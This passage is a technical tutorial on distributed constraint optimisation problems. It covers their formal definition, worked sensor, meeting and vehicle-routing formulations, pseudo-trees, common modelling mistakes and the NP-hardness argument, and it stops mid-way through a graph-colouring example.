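# Distributed constraint optimisation problems: how to model, solve and judge them

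## What a distributed constraint optimisation problem is

A distributed constraint optimisation problem, or DCOP, is a mathematical model of a decision that several agents have to make together. The agents are usually programs, each running on its own device. Each controls part of the decision and can communicate with only some of the others, and they look for the combination of choices with the lowest total cost. The model comes from research on multi-agent systems, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies groups of interacting programs. Its uses include meeting scheduling, sensor networks, power distribution and logistics.

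*Distributed Constraint Optimization for Multiagent Systems* (Modi, 2003) motivates the problem with a field of radar sensors. Each sensor has three radar heads, each covering 120 degrees, and an agent on board chooses which one to switch on, since only one can run at a time. Tracking a target accurately takes three sensors at once, a sensor can follow only one target, and both the radar and the low-bandwidth radio have a short range. Modi places nine sensors in a grid with four targets, weighted 50, 70, 80 and 20 by importance, each within reach of its four closest sensors. The sensors can track only two of the four at once. The best plan is to track the targets worth 80 and 70, which keeps the total weight of the ignored targets down to 50 + 20 = 70. This plan is easy to find with a view of the whole field, but no sensor has that view, and there is no central controller to provide it.

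### The formal definition

A DCOP has five parts, in the notation of Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, a survey of the field:

- a set of agents, a1 to am;
- a set of variables, x1 to xn, at least as many as there are agents;
- a finite domain for each variable, which is the set of values it can take;
- a set of cost functions, f1 to fk, each of which covers some of the variables (its scope) and gives a non-negative cost for every combination of their values;
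- an ownership map, α, which assigns each variable to one agent and leaves no agent without a variable.

An assignment σ gives every variable a value from its domain. Its total cost is the sum

F(σ) = f1(σ) + f2(σ) + … + fk(σ),

where each function depends only on the variables in its scope, and the task is to find the σ that makes F(σ) as small as possible. In the sensor field each sensor is a variable with three values, one per radar head, and the costs are the weights of targets that go untracked.

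Most authors use "constraint" and "cost function" interchangeably, which can confuse newcomers, because in everyday speech a constraint is something one either meets or breaks. A cost function may return the special value ⊥ for a combination that is not allowed. Adding any number to ⊥ gives ⊥, so it behaves as an infinite cost, and a single forbidden combination rules out the whole assignment. A constraint in the everyday sense, called a hard constraint, returns only 0 or ⊥. Some authors use utilities or rewards instead of costs and maximise the sum.

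Yeoh and Yokoo (2012), in *Distributed Problem Solving*, give a small example with both infinite and finite costs. Three wireless access points with overlapping ranges must each pick a channel. Two that pick the same channel interfere, which has infinite cost. Every other pair of channels has a finite cost that reflects how good those channels are locally. The first access point can use channels a, b or c, the second a or b, and the third b or c. Only the allocations (a, b, c), (b, a, c) and (c, a, b) avoid interference, and from the cost tables they cost 0, 10 and 20 respectively. Any of the three would do if only interference mattered, but the finite costs make the first the best.

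The rule that costs are never negative matters for the algorithms because each further constraint can only raise the total or leave it unchanged. The cost of a partial assignment is therefore a lower bound on the cost of every way of completing it. Modi counts the rule as a limit on what the model can express, since it excludes negative terms that would lower the total. The limit seems mild, because domains are finite and adding a large enough constant to every entry of a cost table removes the negative values without changing which assignment is best.

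### What the agents know and what they want

The five parts alone would allow a single computer to solve the problem. Assumptions about who knows what make it distributed. Two agents are neighbours if some constraint involves variables of both. Fioretto and colleagues assume that only an agent and its neighbours know its variables and their domains. Only the agents with variables in a constraint know its cost table, and each agent knows of, and can communicate with, only its neighbours.

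Algorithm designers do not always follow the last of these. Five of the twelve classical algorithms that Fioretto and colleagues compare can require messages between agents that share no constraint.

Most work follows the message model in *The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues, 1998). A message may take any finite time to arrive, but messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent. A link between neighbours means that the two agents' choices affect each other, and Yokoo and colleagues warn against reading it as a cable or radio link. The model simply assumes that some reliable network carries the messages.

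The agents also share the goal of lowering the total cost, so each will accept a higher cost on its own constraints if this lowers the other agents' costs by more. Finally, the agents, domains and costs stay the same during solving, and choosing a value has exactly the effect that the tables give. The classical model makes all of these assumptions, but researchers have since relaxed each one.

Many papers simplify the problem by assuming that each agent owns exactly one variable and that each constraint involves exactly two variables. Because each agent then has only one variable, authors use "agent" and "variable" interchangeably.

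### Where the model came from

The DCOP has two lines of ancestors, one that added costs to constraints and one that added agents.

Both start from the constraint satisfaction problem (CSP), in which each constraint lists the allowed combinations of values and a solution must satisfy all the constraints. Crossword filling and map colouring are familiar examples. The weighted CSP, which Fioretto and colleagues trace to work published in 1981, replaces each list with a table of costs. An ordinary CSP is the special case in which every entry is 0 or ⊥.

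Researchers brought agents into constraint satisfaction in the 1990s. Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues (1992), in *Distributed Constraint Satisfaction for Formalizing Distributed Problem Solving*, proposed distributed constraint satisfaction as a common language for cooperative problem solving, and their 1998 paper developed it in full. In the later paper, Yokoo and colleagues distinguished it from parallel computing. An engineer who spreads a CSP over many processors does so for speed, and can divide the problem in whatever way runs fastest. In a distributed CSP, the knowledge is already scattered among the agents, who must reach a solution from there. Gathering it in one place can take work beyond sending messages, because a constraint may exist only as a complicated function inside one agent's program, which that agent would have to write out as a table before another could use it.

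Satisfaction alone was too rigid for many real tasks, because the constraints often cannot all hold at once, as when there are too few sensors for the targets or too few machines for the jobs. A standard CSP algorithm then reports that no solution exists, which is of little use to someone who still has to run the machines. *Distributed Partial Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Hirayama and Yokoo, 1997) let the agents break constraints and minimised the number of broken constraints involving the worst-off agent. Hirayama and Yokoo had considered minimising the sum instead, but worried that it would allow solutions in which a few agents bear nearly all the violations. The DCOP model uses the sum, so the assignment that is best under F(σ) can still load most of the cost onto one agent.

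The name "distributed constraint optimisation" is older than the model. Liu and Sycara (1995) used it in *Exploiting Problem Structure for Distributed Constraint Optimization* for job-shop scheduling, where agents in charge of machines and jobs tried to keep the weighted lateness of the jobs low. The agent for a chosen bottleneck machine drew up the best schedule it could find for that machine. The other agents did not optimise but tried to satisfy their own constraints around that schedule, and the result was not guaranteed to be optimal.

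The general definition, in which arbitrary cost functions are summed over the whole group, became established with *An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Modi, Shen and colleagues, 2003). The paper also presented ADOPT, the first algorithm that let agents work without taking turns and still guaranteed the optimum. Modi's dissertation appeared the same year, and the same four researchers published a journal article, *ADOPT*, in 2005.

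DCOPs are related to two other models of group decisions. In game theory, each agent pursues its own payoff, and the solution is typically an equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing its choice alone. The goal in a DCOP is instead to minimise the total cost, however it is divided among the agents. Decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs, also have a shared goal, but they cover sequences of actions with uncertain results, such as robots with slipping wheels and noisy sensors finding their way to their destinations. This generality makes them much harder to solve. Finding the best plan is complete for nondeterministic exponential time even with two agents, whereas solving a DCOP is NP-hard.

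### A four-agent instance

A very small DCOP is enough to show how the pieces fit, and to compare algorithms by hand. It has four agents, each owning one variable, x1 to x4, and each variable can be 0 or 1. There are four constraints, between x1 and x2, x1 and x3, x2 and x3, and x2 and x4. All four have the same cost table:

| One variable | The other | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
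| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Modi's dissertation uses this instance, with the same edges and costs, to illustrate the definition and ADOPT. If every agent chooses 0, each constraint has a cost of 1 and the total is 4. If every agent chooses 1, the total is 0, which is optimal because no cost is negative.

With two values and four variables there are only 16 assignments, few enough to check them all. The costs run from 0 to 7. Agents can get stuck at all zeros. If one agent switches from 0 to 1, the total rises to 6 for x1, 7 for x2, 6 for x3 and 5 for x4. All zeros is therefore a local optimum, an assignment that no single agent can improve by changing only its own value. Changing two agents together does not help either, because every such change gives a total of 5 or more. The smallest move that lowers the cost is for x1, x2 and x3 to switch together, which brings it down to 2, and then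 x4 can switch too.

No agent can see any of this directly. Agent x4 has one constraint, with x2, and does not know that x1 and x3 exist. From where it stands, 0 is the right answer as long as x2 stays at 0. (All zeros would also be an equilibrium if each agent cared only about its own constraints, which is one reason why an equilibrium is not good enough here.)

### Drawing the instance as a graph

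The simplest way to picture a DCOP is as a constraint graph, which has a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a constraint. In the four-agent instance, x1, x2 and x3 form a triangle, and x4 is connected only to x2.

A constraint graph loses information when a constraint covers more than two variables. Fioretto and colleagues illustrate their survey with a four-agent problem that has one constraint over x1, x2 and x3 jointly and another over x2 and x4. Its constraint graph is the same as that of Modi's instance, a triangle with a tail. A factor graph distinguishes the two problems because it gives each constraint its own node, joined to the variables in its scope. For Modi's instance, the factor graph has four variable nodes, four constraint nodes and eight edges. Three of the edges meet x2, two each meet x1 and x3, and one meets x4. The factor graph for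 the survey's problem has two constraint nodes and five edges. Constraint nodes are not agents, so one of the agents involved in a constraint does any computing that an algorithm assigns to its node.

The third picture orders the variables in a pseudo-tree, a rooted tree in which any two variables that share a constraint lie on the same branch, one above the other. A depth-first walk through the constraint graph produces one. The walk starts at x1 and goes to x2, then to x3. Both of x3's neighbours are already in the tree, so the walk returns to x2 and goes to x4. The result has x1 at the root, x2 below it, and x3 and x4 side by side below x2. Three of the four constraints are tree edges. The fourth, between x1 and x3, skips a level and is called a back edge.

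This lets agents on different branches work independently. No constraint joins x3 and x4, because they are on different branches, so once x1 and x2 have values, the agents for x3 and x4 can each choose their best value without consulting each other. Every connected constraint graph has at least one pseudo-tree, but in the worst case it is a single chain with no branches, and the agents gain no independence.

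How much one part of the tree depends on the rest is measured by separators. The separator of a node is the set of its ancestors that share a constraint with it or with any of its descendants. In the example:

- x4 has the separator {x2};
- x3 has {x1, x2}, because of the back edge;
- x2 has {x1};
- x1, at the root, has none.

The largest of these sets has two members, so the induced width of the ordering is two. The induced width is the largest number of other agents' choices that an agent may have to allow for at once. To describe its best reply to every situation, x3 needs a table with a row for each combination of x1 and x2, which is 2 × 2 = 4 rows, while x4 needs only two. In general, with d values per variable and induced width w, the largest such table has d^w rows. This size limits the dynamic-programming method in *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization* (Petcu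 and Faltings, 2005), where agents send tables of this kind to one another.

The width depends on the ordering as well as the problem. If the four variables form a chain with x2 at the bottom, x2's separator contains x1, x3 and x4, so the width rises to 3 and the largest table doubles to eight rows. This chain places x4 directly below x3, although the two share no constraint. Modi handles such cases by adding a dummy constraint whose cost is always zero. No ordering of this instance has a width below 2, because the lowest variable in the triangle always has the other two above it. Without the constraint between x1 and x3, the graph would be a tree and the width could drop to 1.

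### Complete and incomplete algorithms

DCOP algorithms are either complete or incomplete. A complete algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal assignment, so on the four-agent instance it must end with all ones, however long that takes. An incomplete algorithm drops this guarantee to save time, memory or messages. Only some incomplete algorithms have a bound on how far their solution can be from the optimum.

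A separate property is being anytime, which means that an algorithm can be stopped at any moment and still give a valid assignment, usually a better one the longer it has run. This is useful in the sensor field, where a perfect plan is worthless if the targets move on before the agents agree on it. An incomplete algorithm is anytime if its agents change their values one at a time, and only when the change lowers the total cost. If it started from all zeros on the four-agent instance, it would stay there at a cost of 4.

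## Modelling scheduling, sensor and routing problems

To state a task as a DCOP, a modeller has to answer five questions:

1. Who are the agents? Usually there is one for each person, device or company with information or authority that the others lack.
2. What does each agent decide? Each decision becomes a variable, and the options become its domain.
3. Which decisions interact? Decisions that affect each other's cost go into the scope of a common constraint.
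4. What does each combination cost? The answers fill in the cost tables.
5. Which combinations are impossible? These get an infinite cost, or a finite penalty large enough to have the same effect.

The second question often has several reasonable answers, and the choice between them can change the solving time by a factor of hundreds. The choice also affects what each agent has to reveal, and to whom.

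Many tasks fit a template in Ottens (2012), *Coordination and Sampling in Distributed Constraint Optimization*. In it, a "coordination need" is anything that several agents have to settle together, such as the time of a meeting or the delivery of a parcel. Every agent involved in a need gets its own variable for it, and a hard constraint over these variables allows only the combinations that settle the matter. Each agent also has one private function over all its variables, which gives its preferences. Ottens maximises utility, but the template works equally well with costs. Because the template separates what the agents must agree on from what each prefers, an agent can work out its preferences by any method.

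### Meetings

Suppose that Ann and Bo have to hold a meeting, M1, and that Bo and Cy have to hold another, M2. Each lasts an hour and can start at 9, 10 or 11. Bo has no preference but cannot attend both at once. Ann and Cy have the following costs:

| Start | Ann's cost for M1 | Cy's cost for M2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 4 |

The lowest-cost time for both M1 and M2 is 10, but Bo cannot attend both at once. The next best time is 11 for M1, at a cost of 1, and 9 for M2, at a cost of 2. The optimum is therefore M1 at 11 and M2 at 10, with a total cost of 1.

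*Taking DCOP to the Real World* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2004) gave three general ways of writing such problems. Its framework consists of resources, which can be people or devices, and events. Each event needs certain resources for a given number of consecutive time slots. It has a value per slot for each resource involved, and each resource's free time also has a value in each slot. The aim is to maximise the value of the scheduled events minus the value of the free time they use. Ann's costs of 3, 0 and 1 correspond to the value of Ann's free time at 9, 10 and 11. In the framework, an event can stay unscheduled if it is not worth the time, whereas both meetings in the example have to take place.

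The most compact formulation has one variable per event, whose value is the starting time. The example then needs only m1 and m2, each with the domain {9, 10, 11}, and three constraints:

- a cost on m1 alone of 3, 0 or 1;
- a cost on m2 alone of 2, 0 or 4;
- a hard constraint that m1 ≠ m2.

There are nine assignments. Three of them clash, and the cheapest of the other six is m1 = 11, m2 = 10.

The difficulty is deciding who owns the variables. If Bo owns both, Ann and Cy have to tell Bo their costs, and Bo solves the whole problem alone. If Ann owns m1 and Cy owns m2, their costs stay private, but Ann has to coordinate with Cy even though they have no meeting together, and Bo has no say in the times. This works only because Bo is indifferent. If Bo also had costs for M1, Ann would need to know them to choose well. As Maheswaran and colleagues point out, the owner of an event needs the authority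 to commit the other participants' time and must know how they value it.

Their formulation with private events avoids this by giving each participant a separate copy of the event. Ann has a1, Bo has b1 and b2, and Cy has c2, all with the domain {9, 10, 11}. The constraints are:

- a cost on a1 alone of 3, 0 or 1;
- a cost on c2 alone of 2, 0 or 4;
- a hard constraint that a1 = b1;
- a hard constraint that b2 = c2;
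- a hard constraint that b1 ≠ b2, which only Bo needs to know.

The constraint graph is a chain, a1–b1–b2–c2. There are now 81 assignments, but the hard constraints still allow only the same six plans. The best is a1 = b1 = 11, b2 = c2 = 10, again with a cost of 1. Ann deals only with Bo and does not need to know that M2 exists. No one else holds a table containing Ann's or Cy's costs.

In the general version, hard constraints join all copies of the same event, and other constraints join all copies owned by the same person. Maheswaran and colleagues allow only constraints between two variables, so they have to put a person's valuations on the constraints between pairs of that person's copies. They divide each event's value equally among these constraints so that the total counts it once. For someone with a single event, such as Ann, they add a dummy variable fixed at 0 to form a pair.

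The remaining formulation has one variable for each person and time slot, whose value is either an event or 0 for free time. The example needs nine variables. Ann's and Cy's have two possible values each and Bo's have three, which gives 2³ × 3³ × 2³ = 1,728 assignments for the same six plans. The constraints are also more awkward. Ann's and Bo's variables have to agree about M1 in every slot, and nobody may have the same one-hour meeting twice. Ensuring that M1 takes place requires a constraint over all three of Ann's slots. Halving the length of the slots doubles the number of variables, whereas in the other formulations it only enlarges the domains.

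Maheswaran and colleagues illustrate the three with a larger case, in which six people have five one-slot events to fit into four slots. Two of the events have three participants and the others have two. Leaving out dummy variables, the counts are:

| What the variables stand for | Ann, Bo and Cy | Six people, five events | In general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 | 5 | one per event |
| Private copies of events | 4 | 12 | one per participant in each event |
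| Time slots | 9 | 24 | one per person in each slot |

All three formulations provably give the optimal schedule, but their solving times differed enormously. Time is measured in cycles. In each cycle, every agent reads its messages, computes, and sends its replies. For two agents with two meetings and eight slots, the search algorithm ADOPT took 14 cycles with events as variables, 97 with private copies and 8,450 with time slots. These figures come from only three runs with random valuations, but the larger tests gave the same ranking. On office scenarios with 8 to 12 meetings, the event formulation was about ten times faster than the one with private copies, and the time-slot formulation did not finish even the simplest scenario.

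The number of variables alone does not predict the difficulty. Maheswaran and colleagues expected ADOPT to need fewer than a hundred cycles with events as variables, as it had on graph-colouring problems of similar size. It needed tens of thousands until they gave the agents a shallower tree and better starting bounds. In the model with private copies, no test finished within 72,000 cycles unless it used the better bounds. With both improvements, they solved a case with 47 variables and 123 constraints, the largest then known for a complete algorithm.

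Private copies also cause trouble for algorithms that change one agent's choice at a time. In the example, all six valid plans become local optima, because any agent that moves alone breaks an equality. No single agent can improve even the worst plan, M1 at 9 and M2 at 11 with a cost of 7. With events as variables, changing m1 to 10 would lower that plan's cost to 4, and only two of the six plans are local optima. This probably helps explain a result in Ottens, who used private copies for 30 agents with 10 to 16 meetings of three people each. Given as much time as a complete algorithm, the local-search methods failed to find any valid schedule for most of the problems.

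### Sensors and targets

Modi's sensor field needs constraints over more than two variables. Number the nine sensors s1 to s9, row by row, and place a target in each of the four squares between them:

| Target's weight | Its four nearest sensors |
|---|---|
| 50 | s1, s2, s4, s5 |
| 70 | s2, s3, s5, s6 |
| 80 | s4, s5, s7, s8 |
| 20 | s5, s6, s8, s9 |

Each target needs three sensors, so three targets would need nine. Any three targets have only eight sensors near them, because one corner sensor is near only the fourth target, so the sensors can track only two targets at once. They can track any pair, since two targets side by side have exactly the six sensors they need and two diagonal targets have seven.

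Let each sensor be an agent whose variable names the target it helps to track. The corner sensors then have one option each, the sensors in the middle of the sides have two, and s5 has four, which makes 2⁴ × 4 = 64 assignments. Each target has one constraint. For the target worth 50 it is

f50(s1, s2, s4, s5) = 0 if at least three of the four sensors choose this target, and 50 otherwise.

The other three have the same form, and their sum is the total weight of the ignored targets. The minimum is 70. Sensors s2, s3 and s6 track the target worth 70, and s4, s7 and s8 track the one worth 80. Sensor s5 can join either group. The corner sensors s1 and s9 each watch their only target alone, which achieves nothing.

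Many algorithms accept only pairwise constraints, but no set of pairwise costs can express the three-out-of-four rule. Modi's first sketch of the problem uses pairwise costs: if one sensor detects a target and a neighbour does not help, the two incur a cost equal to the target's weight, w. This adds a cost even when only the fourth sensor is missing, which the target does not need. Other pairwise costs also fail, because a sum of tables over one or two sensors is determined by its values when at most two sensors are on the target. If those values all equal w, the sum is also w for three or four sensors, so tracking the target would never lower the cost.

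Later in the dissertation, Modi uses one constraint per target over all the sensors that can contribute, but with graded costs:

| Sensors on the target | Cost under the three-sensor rule | Modi's graded cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | w/4 |
| 2 | w | w/2 |
| 1 | w | w |

This difference changes the answer. On the nine-sensor grid, the graded costs are lowest when the target worth 80 gets four sensors, those worth 70 and 50 get two each, and the one worth 20 gets one. This plan costs 0 + 35 + 25 + 20 = 80, whereas every plan that tracks two targets properly costs at least 82.5. If accurate tracking takes three sensors, this plan tracks only one target accurately and leaves a total weight of 140 without accurate tracking, twice as much as necessary. Graded costs suit tasks in which a rough position from two sensors is useful. Modi offered the formulation as an informal illustration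 of what constraints can express, and did not prove it correct.

An algorithm limited to pairwise constraints can still handle the three-sensor rule if the modeller adds a variable for each target. Its value is the group of three sensors that will track the target, or "none". With four sensors in range there are four possible groups, so the domain has five values. Choosing "none" costs the target's weight. A pairwise hard constraint links the target's variable to each of its sensors, with infinite cost if the chosen group includes the sensor but the sensor chooses another target. The grid needs four extra variables and 16 of these constraints. Modi suggests a conversion of this kind, known as the dual form. For a related problem without costs, Modi gives each sensor its own copy of the target's variable and ties the copies together with equality constraints, as with private copies of a meeting.

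Maheswaran and colleagues treat a sensor task as a meeting problem. Corridors are divided into squares with a sensor at every corner. A square counts as observed only if all the sensors at its corners focus on it in the same time slot, so observing a square is a meeting of four sensors. Under this stricter rule, the nine-sensor grid could observe only one square per slot, because all four squares need s5, and a full round would take four slots.

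Some sensors can also move. The survey by Fioretto and colleagues opens with a team of mobile sensors that exchange information as they try to locate several targets. One round of movement can be a DCOP in which each sensor's variable is its next position. Each target has a constraint over every sensor that could come within range, and its cost is how far the target's coverage would fall short of what it needs. If eight sensors could reach a target, and each can stay where it is or step in one of four directions, the constraint's table has 5⁸ = 390,625 entries. After each move the domains and scopes change, so the agents face a new DCOP. A sensor may also discover an obstacle only after moving, in which case the costs it used were wrong.

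### Vehicle routing

In a vehicle routing problem, a fleet has to visit customers by the shortest routes. When there are several depots, someone also has to decide which depot serves which customer. This decision suits a DCOP if the depots belong to different companies, because each company can plan its own routes and only has to agree with the others on who serves each customer.

Take a straight road with depots at 0 and 10 and customers at 2, 6 and 8. Each depot has one vehicle, which drives to its farthest customer and back, serving the others on the way. There are eight ways to divide the customers:

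| Served from depot 0 | Depot 0's tour | Depot 10's tour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 and 6 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 and 8 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 6 and 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| all three | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The best split gives customer 2 to depot 0 and the other two to depot 10, for a total of 12.

The cost of a tour has to be a function of the depot's whole set of customers, because it is not the sum of a separate cost for each customer. From depot 10, serving customer 6 alone costs 8 and serving customer 8 alone costs 4, but serving both costs 8, because the vehicle passes customer 8 on the way to customer 6. Corrections for pairs of customers do not fix this. If the tables for depot 10 give the right cost for every single customer and every pair, they add up to 12 for all three customers, but the true length is 16.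 Adding separate costs can lead to the wrong plan as well as the wrong total. If the only customers were at 4 and 6, sending each to its nearest depot would cost 8 + 8 = 16, but either depot could serve both for 12.

Léauté, Ottens and Faltings (2010), in *Ensuring Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multiple-Depot Vehicle Routing Problems*, built a DCOP on these lines. Each depot is an agent with a yes/no variable for whether it will serve each customer within a fixed distance. For each customer, a hard constraint over all the depots within range requires exactly one of them to serve it. For each depot, a cost function over all its variables gives the length of its best routes for the customers it accepts. The straight-road example has six variables, three hard constraints that each join the two depots, and two cost functions, each over three variables and private to one depot.

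A depot does not need to store its private cost function as a table. When it needs a value, it calls an ordinary routing program, which sends no messages to other agents. But each call solves an NP-hard problem, and a depot that can see 20 customers has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of customers to evaluate. Limiting which customers each depot can see keeps this number down, and means that two companies have to coordinate only if they can see a common customer. Léauté and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of four depots and four customers, in which each depot sees two customers and does not know that the depot opposite exists. *Coordinating Logistics Operations with Privacy Guarantees* (Léauté and Faltings, 2011) also assigns customers to companies through a DCOP, and uses routing benchmarks to compare two privacy-preserving algorithms.

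Ottens and Faltings (2008), in *Coordinating Agent Plans Through Distributed Constraint Optimization*, used a different set of variables for trucks that collect and deliver parcels in overlapping regions. Each truck has one variable, whose value is the set of shared parcels it will collect. The driving cost then depends on that variable alone and was computed in advance for every set, but coordination is harder to express. Pairwise constraints can prevent two trucks from choosing the same parcel, but ensuring that one of them collects it takes a constraint over all the trucks that could. The paper's alternative adds a variable for each parcel, whose value is the truck that will collect it. A hard constraint between this variable and that of each possible truck ensures that the parcel is assigned to the truck if and only if the truck's set includes the parcel. Every constraint then involves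 at most two variables, and two trucks cannot collect the same parcel because its variable can take only one value.

Ottens and Faltings used the version with parcel variables because their algorithm, ASODPOP, could not handle larger constraints. They tested it with 15 trucks on a map of 50 cities, using 40 random instances for each setting. In one series they fixed the number of parcels at 20 and varied the number of cities in overlapping regions from 10 to 30. In another they fixed the overlap at 20 cities and varied the number of parcels from 15 to 30. ASODPOP passes promising partial solutions up a tree of agents before all the information has arrived. It approached the optimum much faster than ADOPT and used about a hundredth as many messages. DSA, a randomised local search, did not come close to the optimum. ADOPT did slightly less sequential computation when messages were not counted,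 but lost this advantage when they were. Ottens and Faltings say the approach needs regions that overlap only a little, because if every truck could collect every parcel, each truck's domain would contain every possible set of parcels.

In the 2012 thesis, Ottens returned to yes/no variables and allowed parcels to go undelivered. A courier earned a fixed payment per unit of weight, and the goal was to maximise payments minus driving costs. Since nobody has to take a parcel, the only remaining rule is that no two couriers may take the same one, which pairwise constraints express exactly. The tests had 10 couriers, 40 parcels and 100 cities, with 99 random instances for each setting and a 30-minute limit per run. Three search algorithms, including ADOPT, solved so few instances that Ottens left them out of the rest of the comparison. The best complete method was O-DPOP, in which agents report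 their options one at a time, starting with the best. It was faster than DPOP, the dynamic-programming method of Petcu and Faltings, and made fewer calls to the couriers' routing programs.

O-DPOP's advantage depended on getting the options in the right order, but ordering them correctly would have required solving a routing problem for every set of parcels. Ottens's couriers instead assumed that carrying more parcels is always more profitable. With a payment of 500 per unit of weight, O-DPOP found the optimum. With a payment of 200, some parcels cost more to deliver than they earned, and O-DPOP sometimes missed the optimum, although it still did better than local search. The quality of the private routing program therefore limits the quality of the joint plan, even if the coordination algorithm is complete.

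Ottens also tried a simple auction, the Contract Net protocol. The couriers in range of a parcel bid for it according to how much it would add to their profit, and the highest bidder keeps it permanently. The auction always produced a plan, and it was very fast because a courier needs only one calculation per offer. At the higher payment its plans were about as good as those from local search, but at the lower payment they were considerably worse. Its weakness is that it cannot undo an earlier award. In the straight-road example, suppose depot 0 wins customer 2 first. Customer 6 would then add 8 to either depot's tour. If depot 0 wins this tie, the total is 16 whoever gets customer 8, and the auction cannot produce the plan with a total of 12.

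Auctions nevertheless remain a serious alternative for large fleets. *Large-scale collaborative vehicle routing* (Los, Schulte and colleagues, 2022) uses auction-based methods for carriers that share orders as they arrive, and notes that earlier studies of the gains from sharing covered only small cases with few carriers.

### Common modelling mistakes

A common mistake is to put more variables into a constraint than it needs. A table over k variables with d values each has d^k entries. Suppose Bo has six half-hour meetings to fit into 20 half-hour slots. A single constraint that forbids all clashes has 20⁶ = 64 million entries. Fifteen pairwise constraints, one for each pair of meetings, rule out the same clashes with 15 × 400 = 6,000 entries. All six variables still constrain each other after the split, so the induced width is still at least five, but the agents have far less to store and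 can use algorithms that accept only pairwise constraints.

If a constraint does not split into constraints on pairs of variables, an extra variable may help. In the truck problem, suppose that four trucks can collect a certain parcel and that each shares five parcels with others, so its variable has 2⁵ = 32 values. The rule that one of the four must collect the parcel takes a table of 32⁴ entries, just over a million. With an extra variable for which truck collects the parcel, four tables of 4 × 32 = 128 entries each are enough. A tour length cannot be split this way, and it is better to leave it as one large function inside one agent than to approximate it with pairwise functions.

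Another mistake is to replace a hard constraint with a penalty that is too small. If the penalty for Bo's clash is only 0.5, the lowest-cost plan puts both meetings at 10. With private copies and a penalty of 0.5 on the equality constraints, the lowest-cost plan has Ann attending M1 at 10 and Bo attending it at 11. In both cases the penalty has to exceed 1, the cost of the best valid plan. The effect can be more drastic in routing. With a penalty of 3 for each unserved customer on the straight road, the lowest-cost plan leaves both vehicles at home and incurs a total penalty of 9, instead of driving 12.

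A penalty is safe if it exceeds the most that the agents could save by breaking a rule. A simple upper bound on this saving is the sum of the differences between the largest and smallest finite costs in each of the other constraints. For the two meetings this gives 3 + 4 = 7, provided that at least one valid plan exists. Maheswaran and colleagues use a similar argument for their utility-maximising framework. An event's utility is at most the number of participants times the number of slots times the highest value per slot. If the penalty is larger than this product, dropping an event is always better than scheduling it in conflict with another. Since the highest value may be private, they suggest using an upper limit set for the whole system.

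An infinite penalty avoids this calculation, but it can leave a local search with no guidance, because a plan with one clash scores as badly as a plan with twenty. Ottens therefore gave the local-search algorithms finite penalties and kept hard constraints for the others. With finite penalties, the modeller has to check that the final plan breaks no rules, since a low total does not guarantee it.

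The choice of owners can also expose private data before the agents send any messages. Every agent that owns a variable in a constraint normally knows that constraint's cost table. If Ann's preferences for M1 were part of a table over a1 and b1, Bo would know them from the start. Putting the preferences in a cost on a1 alone gives the same total and keeps them with Ann. Similarly, if a variable records which truck collects a parcel, the variable's owner learns which truck it is.

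The solution itself reveals some information, however carefully the modeller assigns the variables. If a customer is within range of only two depots, the one that does not serve it knows that the other does. Léauté and colleagues call such information semi-private. With three depots in range, a depot that does not serve the customer cannot tell from its own result which of the other two does.

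## Why the problems are NP-hard, and which instances are easy

Rewriting a problem can make it hundreds of times faster to solve, but no formulation removes the underlying difficulty. Sixty agents with two options each have 2^60 assignments, about 10^18. A computer that checks a billion per second would need 36 years to check them all, and each additional agent doubles the time. Good algorithms skip most of this work on many instances, but because the problem is NP-hard, there is reason to doubt that any algorithm can do so on all of them.

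### The decision version

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes/no problems that have a fast algorithm. NP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

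NP is a class of yes-or-no problems, so the theory starts from the decision version of a DCOP: given a number K, is there an assignment σ with F(σ) ≤ K? This version is in NP because such an assignment proves that the answer is yes, and checking it takes one look-up in each cost table, a sum and a comparison with K. In the four-agent instance with K = 0, setting every variable to 1 proves that the answer is yes, and checking this takes four look-ups. In the routing problems, finding a single cost can require solving an NP-hard routing problem, but the proof can include the routes, whose lengths are easy to add.

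A "no" answer has no known short proof in general, so agents that hold an optimal assignment may have no quick way to confirm that it is optimal. The four-agent instance is an exception because no total can be below 0.

A solver for the decision version can also find the optimum. Suppose that all costs are whole numbers and that the largest entries of the tables add up to C. Binary search between 0 and C finds the minimum cost in about log₂ C calls to the solver. The search then tries values for x1 until the solver confirms that the minimum is still achievable, keeps that value, and moves on to x2. With n variables and d values each, this takes at most n × d further calls. In the four-agent instance, C is 8, so four calls find the minimum and four more, one per variable, find the optimal assignment, which sets every variable to 1.

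### Three values: graph colouring

In the 3-colouring problem, one has to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the vertices of a graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. It is one of the standard NP-complete problems. Any graph turns into a DCOP as follows:

- each vertex becomes an agent with one variable, whose three values are the colours;
- each edge becomes a constraint that costs 1 if its two ends have the same colour and 0 otherwise.

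F(σ) is then the number of edges whose ends have the same colour. It is 0 exactly when σ is a proper colouring, so the optimum is 0 exactly when the graph has a 3-colouring. The translation takes polynomial time because it needs only one variable per vertex and one table of nine entries per edge. A polynomial-time DCOP algorithm would therefore decide 3-colouring, and with it every problem in NP, in polynomial time, so DCOPs are NP-hard. The decision version is NP-complete, even for K = 0.

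Four mutually connected vertices make a good check. With three colours, at least two of the four must share one, and those two have an edge between them, so the cost is at least 1. Colouring them 1, 2, 3 and 1 costs exactly 1. The 81 assignments divide up like this:

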